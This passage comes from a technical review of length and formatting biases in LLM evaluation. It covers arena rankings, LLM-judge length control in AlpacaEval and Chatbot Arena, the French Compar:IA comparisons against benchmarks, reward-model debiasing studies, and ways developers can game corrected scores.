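Elhassan and colleagues also describe a negative association between a model's preference rating and its safety scores, but their published figures don't support it. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmlessness failures, which would most naturally mean that preferred models failed less. Recalculating it from the 12 models in the results table gives about −0.06, which is almost no relationship. The paper's main example is the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, which had a failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for the more cautious Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference.

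Even the lack of a relationship across models is hard to interpret, because the models answered different cases. For example, only models that accept images had to read electrocardiograms, and 89.9% of the answers on those failed on accuracy or harmlessness.

Comparing the two answers within each pair avoids this problem because both address the same case. Elhassan and colleagues had full data for 5,168 pairs. The table shows how the same clinician scored the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

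| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians chose the less harmful one 93% of the time (54 of 58). When they differed in accuracy, clinicians chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Preference and safety therefore had a strong positive association, the opposite of what a reader would expect from the paper's title.

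Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 46.0% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage in harmlessness. Nearly all of these were ties, in which clinicians considered both answers equally safe and had to choose on other grounds. The researchers are right that such votes carry no information about safety, so a ranking built from many of them can place a persuasive model above a safer one.

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different properties predicted the votes, using a pseudo-$R^2$ that is 0 when a regression predicts no better than chance and 1 when it predicts perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness alone reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. They call the second group "surface" features and conclude that these slightly outweigh safety. But completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where an omitted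 warning can injure a patient. The two groups also overlap heavily, since the combined figure would have been well above 0.731 if each had predicted a separate part of the votes. The analysis doesn't report length on its own, so we can't tell from it how many votes depended on length.

The 93% and 97% are probably too favourable. A clinician who has just chosen an answer may score it generously, and someone who overlooks a dangerous error will prefer the answer and rate it as safe. Having other clinicians score the answers without seeing the votes would remove the first problem, but fixing the second requires specialists to check each claim.

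### Errors in longer answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, checked claims one by one, though for encyclopedia-style questions. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses and concepts in music, at five requested lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software split each answer into single facts, looked for each fact on Wikipedia, and searched Google for those it couldn't find. Anything still unsupported counted as an error. The software agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of a sample of 786 facts.

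The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones, and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions. Longer answers therefore contained a larger share of errors, but they also contained far more correct information. Suppose that a 100-word biography has 20 facts and that the number grows in proportion to length:

| | 100 words | 500 words | Added by the extra 400 words |
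|---|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 18.9 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| Unsupported facts | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

About 90% of the added facts are right. The percentages alone don't determine which answer is better, because that depends on what the reader needs. Someone writing a quiz about an actor would probably want the longer version, while someone checking a drug dose might prefer an answer with one error to an answer with nine.

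Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that accuracy depended on how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic. Four hundred words on early life or on career were 86.0% accurate, compared with 88.3% when the same number of words covered both. The researchers conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less reliable details. Early mistakes did not spread, since putting a false statement in the first sentence hardly changed accuracy in the rest of the biography. The length of the preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words or 400.

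Some of the decline may come from the checking method. Details late in a long biography tend to be obscure, and an obscure fact can be true without appearing on Wikipedia or in the first few search results. The researchers also used mainly one model and set the lengths themselves. On an arena, a model writes more when it has more to say, so its longer answers may not show the same decline. The experiment is closer to Dubois and colleagues' test, in which asking for more detail raised win rates. A developer who adds such a request may increase both the model's votes and its error rate, but nobody has measured both on the same answers.

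### The French rankings against seven benchmarks

If formatting misleads voters, removing its influence should bring an arena's ranking closer to the results of tests that formatting can't affect. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for Compar:IA. They compared seven capability benchmarks with three versions of the ranking: the original, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for formatting, length and language. The broadest benchmark is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

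The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two rankings and reach 1 when it is identical.

| Benchmark | Models matched | Original | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
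| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but this is weak evidence in favour of the original ranking, because every 95% interval for the change includes zero. For the Epoch index, the interval runs from a fall of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. The seven results are also not independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows, and a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others.

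The full adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations, usually by more. The correlation with the Epoch index fell by 0.081, with an interval for the change from −0.199 to +0.005. This is only a hint, though the best in the data, that the adjustment removes some real quality along with presentation, which would make sense if longer answers with more specific vocabulary often contain more substance.

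The comparison also misses the models for which the adjustment matters most. Even the best-covered benchmark includes only 38 of the 116 ranked models. The models matched to the Epoch index don't include GPT-5.3, which style control lifts to the top of the live leaderboard, or Mistral Medium, which it drops from 2nd to 28th. Among the models that are included, style control doesn't always correct a surprising ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch index and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 140.3, yet French voters rank Gemini 2.5 Flash ten places higher, and style control widens the gap to fifteen.

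More matched models would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't show how to interpret them. Most of these benchmarks test maths, science, programming or puzzles. Visitors to Compar:IA also ask for advice, drafts and explanations in French. A model can be excellent at those tasks without solving any FrontierMath problems, so a ranking of helpfulness should differ from a ranking of mathematical ability.

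A higher correlation wouldn't prove that voters were right to reward formatting either. If newer models were better at maths and were also trained to use more bold text, voters who picked whichever answer had more bold text, without reading the answers, would produce a ranking that agreed with the maths tests. Adjusting for formatting would lower the agreement, even though voters had learned nothing about the individual answers from their formatting.

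Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French ranking with four versions of LMArena's ranking. Adjusting for formatting brought it slightly closer to all four, but the intervals again included zero. LMArena's ratings also come from voters, so closer agreement may mean only that the two groups of voters have similar preferences after adjusting for formatting.

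## What a correction should remove

None of the independent checks shows that an adjusted ranking is more accurate than a raw one, so how much of a preference for length or formatting to remove depends on the purpose of the ranking. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers, for example, did not control for length at first because the data they analysed showed similar biases in people. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, though, developers could raise their scores by lengthening outputs in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

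### Three purposes

When a judge is used as a cheap substitute for human voters, its verdicts should match theirs, so a correction should remove only the part of the judge's preference that exceeds people's own. Any preference that people share is part of what the judge has to predict. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that removing the influence of a feature that both people and judges value can widen the gap between them.

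Other users want to compare only the content of answers, so they need to remove the whole effect of length and formatting from both human votes and judges' verdicts. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the site's account of its style control, imagines one model that writes correct but terse answers and another that writes long, attractive, less accurate ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang argue that no single number can show which is better, so a leaderboard should separate style from substance.

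If the operator of a public leaderboard cares most about stopping developers from climbing the rankings without improving their models, the correction should cover whatever a developer can easily change. One sentence in a prompt can change an answer's length, formatting or tone, but it won't let a model solve a maths problem it couldn't solve before. Such a correction might have to cover more than length and markdown, since Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick still ranked far above the downloadable one after style control. It would also remove credit for easily added features that help readers, such as a warning in bold.

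An invented example shows how much the purpose of a correction matters. A judge picks an answer 60% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer than its rival, or log odds of 0.405. A regression attributes 0.35 of this to length and the remaining 0.055 to the answer's other advantages. In a regression on human votes, the coefficient for length is only 0.10. Prompting a model for more detail makes its answers one standard deviation longer and raises its log odds with this judge by 0.30.

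| Purpose | Amount removed | Log odds left | Longer answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.405 | 60% |
| Predict human votes | 0.25 (0.35 − 0.10) | 0.155 | 54% |
| Compare content apart from length | 0.35 | 0.055 | 51% |
| Resist gaming | 0.30 | 0.105 | 53% |

If people agree with the judge about the answer's other advantages, they also choose it 54% of the time. Removing the whole effect would leave the judge below the human rate by 0.10 in log odds, or about 17 points on the rating scale, which is enough to reorder closely ranked models. The amount to remove for gaming has to come from an experiment with prompts, because a regression on existing answers can't show what happens when a developer deliberately lengthens them. That amount could exceed 0.35 if the prompt led the model to add useful content.

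### The length-control regression

Dubois and colleagues chose to remove the whole effect. Their regression predicts the judge's verdict when model $m$ and the baseline $b$ both answer instruction $x$. In slightly simpler notation, it is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s_m}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability.

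The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in overall strength between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The middle term is the effect of length. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s_m$ is the standard deviation of their difference across the instructions. The tanh function is 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. It then flattens out toward 1, so extra length beyond that has little effect. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts on model $m$ depend on length. Each model has its own coefficient, whereas Chatbot Arena's style control uses one length coefficient for all models.

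The last term accounts for differences between instructions. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, which may be worse at coding than at writing emails. $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty changes model $m$'s chances. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions:

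$$\text{Length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_x\; \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The result estimates how often the judge would have preferred model $m$ if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. It still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

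The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. A drawback is that $\phi_m$ depends on how much that one model's answers vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training methods, points out that the estimate needs both long and short answers from each model and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. It raises the problem because one of its own training runs had lengthened a model's answers by an average of 1,883 characters.

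If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the tanh value is almost always close to 1. The regression then can't separate the effect of length from that of greater strength. Dubois and colleagues also add a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so the regression would probably attribute most of the advantage to strength. The correction may therefore be too weak for the most verbose models, where it is most needed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing variation in length.

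### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the gain is plausible but not certain.

They also tested two simpler corrections. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Length balancing calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two.

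| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across concise, standard and verbose prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length control | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length normalisation | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length balancing | 0.95 | 15% |

All three corrections moved AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters. This is surprising, because those voters rewarded length too. The comparison predates Chatbot Arena's style control, so the voters' preference for length was still in the ranking that AlpacaEval was meant to match.

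### How removing a shared preference can help

In the invented example, the uncorrected judge overstates the human preference for length by 0.25 in log odds (0.35 − 0.10). Removing the whole effect reduces the error to an understatement of 0.10. But if the judge's coefficient had been 0.15, the same correction would have doubled the error, from 0.05 to 0.10. When both coefficients are positive, removing the whole effect brings the judge closer to people only if its coefficient is more than twice theirs.

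Wu and Aji's experiment doesn't settle whether the GPT-4 judge passed that threshold. The judge's preference for the longer of two correct answers was about three times the crowd's in log odds. However, GPT-4 had stronger preferences about nearly everything, and multiplying all of a judge's preferences by three leaves its ranking unchanged.

The judge and the voters may also have rewarded different kinds of length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, gained 20 places under length control, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's Mistral-based model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, lost 8 places. Most of the largest losses were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with developers having exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers.

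If those models had learned to add words that raised the judge's scores but did little for readers, voters could have favored longer answers in general without favoring the words these models added. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants, for example, chose the artificially lengthened version of an answer only about a third of the time. If the models were padding in this way, removing the judge's whole length effect would help mainly because it removes the credit for padding, even though it also removes some credit for useful detail.

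### Estimating the excess directly

Maia Polo and colleagues propose a correction that removes only the excess. They assume that the judge's score for a pair of answers depends on a human preference score and on features such as length:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

Here $X$ contains the features, $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the judge's preferences, and $\gamma$ measures how much the judge departs from people on each feature. If $\gamma$ for length is zero, the judge gives length the same relative weight as people do.

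The method estimates the judge's probability of each verdict, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling its verdict many times. It converts these probabilities into a score, $Z_{\text{judge}}$, which is the log odds when the choice is simply between A and B. A regression then predicts the human verdicts from this score and the features, which yields $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The method needs some human votes on the same answers, but it doesn't require access to the judge's weights.

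With other features held constant, all six LLM judges tested rewarded length less than Chatbot Arena voters did, with text-length coefficients ranging from −0.54 to −2.05. This contradicts the simple explanation that LLM judges reward length more than people do and that length control works by removing the difference.

A judge with a negative coefficient can still prefer long answers, because $\beta Z_{\text{human}}$ already includes the preference it shares with people. The coefficient can also be negative without the judge undervaluing length as such. Suppose people prefer the more complete of two answers, longer answers are usually more complete, and the judge often fails to detect what is missing. When the judge scores two answers equally, people will still tend to choose the longer one. Length will then act in the regression as a proxy for the completeness that the judge missed, and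 $\gamma$ will be negative. A judge that made enough mistakes of this kind could get a negative coefficient even if it favoured padding.

Someone who only wants to predict votes doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The best prediction for these judges gives long answers extra credit, so removing their whole length effect would move them further from the voters. But giving that credit would reward padding, so anyone trying to stop developers from padding answers should not use this correction.

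### When length carries completeness

The main objection to removing the whole effect of length is that longer answers often contain more information. If that is mainly why they win more often, as Hu and colleagues argue, a full adjustment penalises models for including information that led the judge to prefer their answers.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a step on the causal path from the model to the verdict. A better model may explain more, which makes its answer longer, and the judge prefers the result. Setting the length term to zero removes that whole path, including any part in which the explanation helped the reader. What would happen "at the same length" is also ambiguous, because an editor could shorten an answer by cutting either repetition or a necessary warning, and the regression doesn't specify which.

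Li and colleagues call length a confounder, an outside influence to separate from ability, but concede that choosing confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. Neither their style control nor AlpacaEval's length control can identify how much of the length coefficient reflects longer answers being more complete.

A leaderboard that has to resist gaming should arguably adjust fully for length, even if that removes some real quality from the score, because a prompt asking for more detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate without making the model any better. But a full adjustment also gives developers no reason to make an answer longer when the question needs it. The argument is therefore weaker for a user who is choosing an assistant and wants complete answers.

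### Matching or specifying the length

Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, AdapAlpaca, that controls for length without subtracting anything. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline answer, regardless of length, while AdapAlpaca picks a baseline answer from the same length range as the answer being tested. A 300-word answer is therefore compared with another of about 300 words, and the judge can reward whichever contains more useful information.

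Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the TÜLU 2 models, this training produced larger gains on AlpacaEval than on AdapAlpaca, so part of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

Matching answers by length preserves differences in quality between answers of similar length, but it ignores whether that length suited the question. If someone asked whether a shop is open on Sunday, AdapAlpaca would compare a 300-word reply only with other long replies, so it could win even though the user would have preferred a one-line answer.

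*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that many prompts have no correct length unless the user states one. A request for information about a tennis player, for example, could call for three sentences or several pages. The researchers therefore added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval instructions. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also served as the baseline. Any answer over the limit lost automatically, and a GPT-4 judge compared the rest with the baseline.

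This prevents a model from winning by writing more than the baseline, but it also tests how well the model keeps to a word limit. GPT-4o exceeded the limit in 39.0% of cases and won 35.7% of all comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded it in 10.2% and won 38.5%, so it ranked higher. Without the automatic losses, GPT-4o won about 59% of its remaining comparisons (35.7 ÷ 61.0) and Llama about 43% (38.5 ÷ 89.8). The violations therefore account for Llama's lead, although the two models may have stayed within the limit on different questions.

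A user who has to fill a small text box may want exactly this ranking, but it is less useful to someone who would happily read twenty extra words. The judge's preference for length can still affect the ranking. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit, so a model that answers well in half the words is always compared with a longer answer.

### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side and explain what the adjustment removes. They think controlling for length and markdown can be reasonable, but that an arena shouldn't present the result as the one correct ranking. A large gap between a model's two ranks would show that its position depends heavily on presentation, without implying that either rank is wrong.

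Zilinskas and colleagues also want arenas to specify the adjustments in advance, because an operator who could choose among several after seeing the results might, even unintentionally, choose the one that puts the expected models at the top. They point out that GPT-5.3's rise to first place on Compar:IA makes the adjusted ranking more believable to people who already thought it was the best model, but doesn't validate the ranking.

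In their comparison with LMArena, the raw French ranking of the 49 models on both sites had a correlation of 0.792 with LMArena's raw ranking. Adjusting the French ranking for formatting, length and language lowered this to 0.710 (95% interval for the fall, 0.010 to 0.162). If voters on both sites reward similar features, removing that preference from only one ranking would reduce their agreement. The adjustment also covered features such as lexical diversity, so length alone may not be responsible.

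Publishing both rankings takes little extra work and serves readers with different purposes. It does less to discourage gaming, because developers will try to improve whichever ranking appears first on the page or in the news.

### Gaming the corrected score

Length control reduces what a developer can gain from longer answers but doesn't eliminate it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limit raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. At the best setting, its win rate equaled that of Mistral Medium, a much stronger model.

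Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very tight length limit forces an answer to leave things out. Either way, a developer can search for the length that scores best, so the corrected score still depends on the prompt as well as the model.

A correction can also create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues truncated nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%. But in the resulting data, short answers almost always lost and full-length ones usually won, so a regression without the penalty on $\phi_m$ attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

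The penalty limits this attack by making the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. It reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. Length normalisation was more robust. The attack gained 3.6 points under it, compared with 8.5 under the penalised regression and 40.8 under length balancing. Anyone reading the truncated answers would notice the trick immediately, but an automated leaderboard needs a separate check for it.

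### Retraining and overcorrection

Developers can also try to remove a preference from a reward model by retraining it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as extra length or list formatting. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer. Across the five features they studied, retraining lowered the model's rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

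Nearly all of that improvement came from two features outside length and formatting:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The gain for length is about three pairs in 100, and the researchers had collected human votes on only 100 pairs per feature, so it could be due to chance. Before retraining, the reward models chose the structured version about as often as people did. Retraining still taught them to avoid it, because the feature was in the losing answer in every added example.

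Bharadwaj and colleagues state that a model should prefer a feature as often as people do, which need not be 50% of the time. Their training method, however, lowers every preference regardless of the human rate. This helps when the model prefers a feature more often than people do, but does harm when the two rates already match. A better-targeted version could mix in examples where people preferred the longer or more structured answer, in proportion to how often people prefer such answers.

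Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found overcorrection in widely used reward models. They tested five on school maths problems, each with an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct solution of ordinary length (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct solution (477 words). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is ordinary or verbose.

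An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution far more often when that solution was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, chose a concise wrong solution more often when the correct one was verbose than when it was of ordinary length. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the verbose versions, so any mistakes it introduced could partly explain why the newer models chose them less often.

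The correlation between length and reward alone would not have revealed this. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the reward from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that overcorrected, still had a positive correlation of 0.267 with length. Longer natural answers are often better, so a model can penalise verbosity and still score longer answers higher on average. Increasing the length penalty because of that correlation would worsen the model's mistakes on correct verbose answers.

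Fein and colleagues' method can correct a bias for or against length. They compared a reward model's internal activations for verbose and concise correct solutions, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. For DeBERTa, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which is the expected direction if the model had been penalising length.

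The practical benefit was modest. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can't apply it to proprietary judges such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

### One correction for several judges

A correction that suits one judge can create a bias in another. If a second judge in the earlier example has a length coefficient of only 0.05, it gives the longer answer log odds of 0.105, or a 53% chance of winning, close to the human rate of 54%. Subtracting the first judge's 0.35 would lower the log odds to −0.245 and the win rate to 44%, so a judge with almost no length bias would appear to prefer short answers.

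Real judges differ enough for this to happen. In Soumik's experiment with padded answers, Llama 3.3 70B usually chose the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one slightly more often, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Soumik advises users to test their own judge instead of assuming that it favours length. They also need to test it with their own prompt, since asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it favour the longer answers.

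If the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues reported were right, a correction fitted to GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 would mostly penalise long answers when applied to a judge from 2026. But those correlations may result from a calculation error, so they don't justify dropping length control without testing the judge.

Refitting the regression for each judge doesn't make the judges' scores interchangeable. Dubois and colleagues recalculated length-controlled win rates with three judges. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but the models differed enough in ability to make ranking them easy. Length control also doesn't correct a judge's preference for its own outputs.

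GPT-4's preference for length also differed across Saito and colleagues' three writing tasks. An operator who changes the judge, the prompt or the mix of questions should therefore refit the correction. To remove only the excess preference, the operator also needs new human votes on the same answers.
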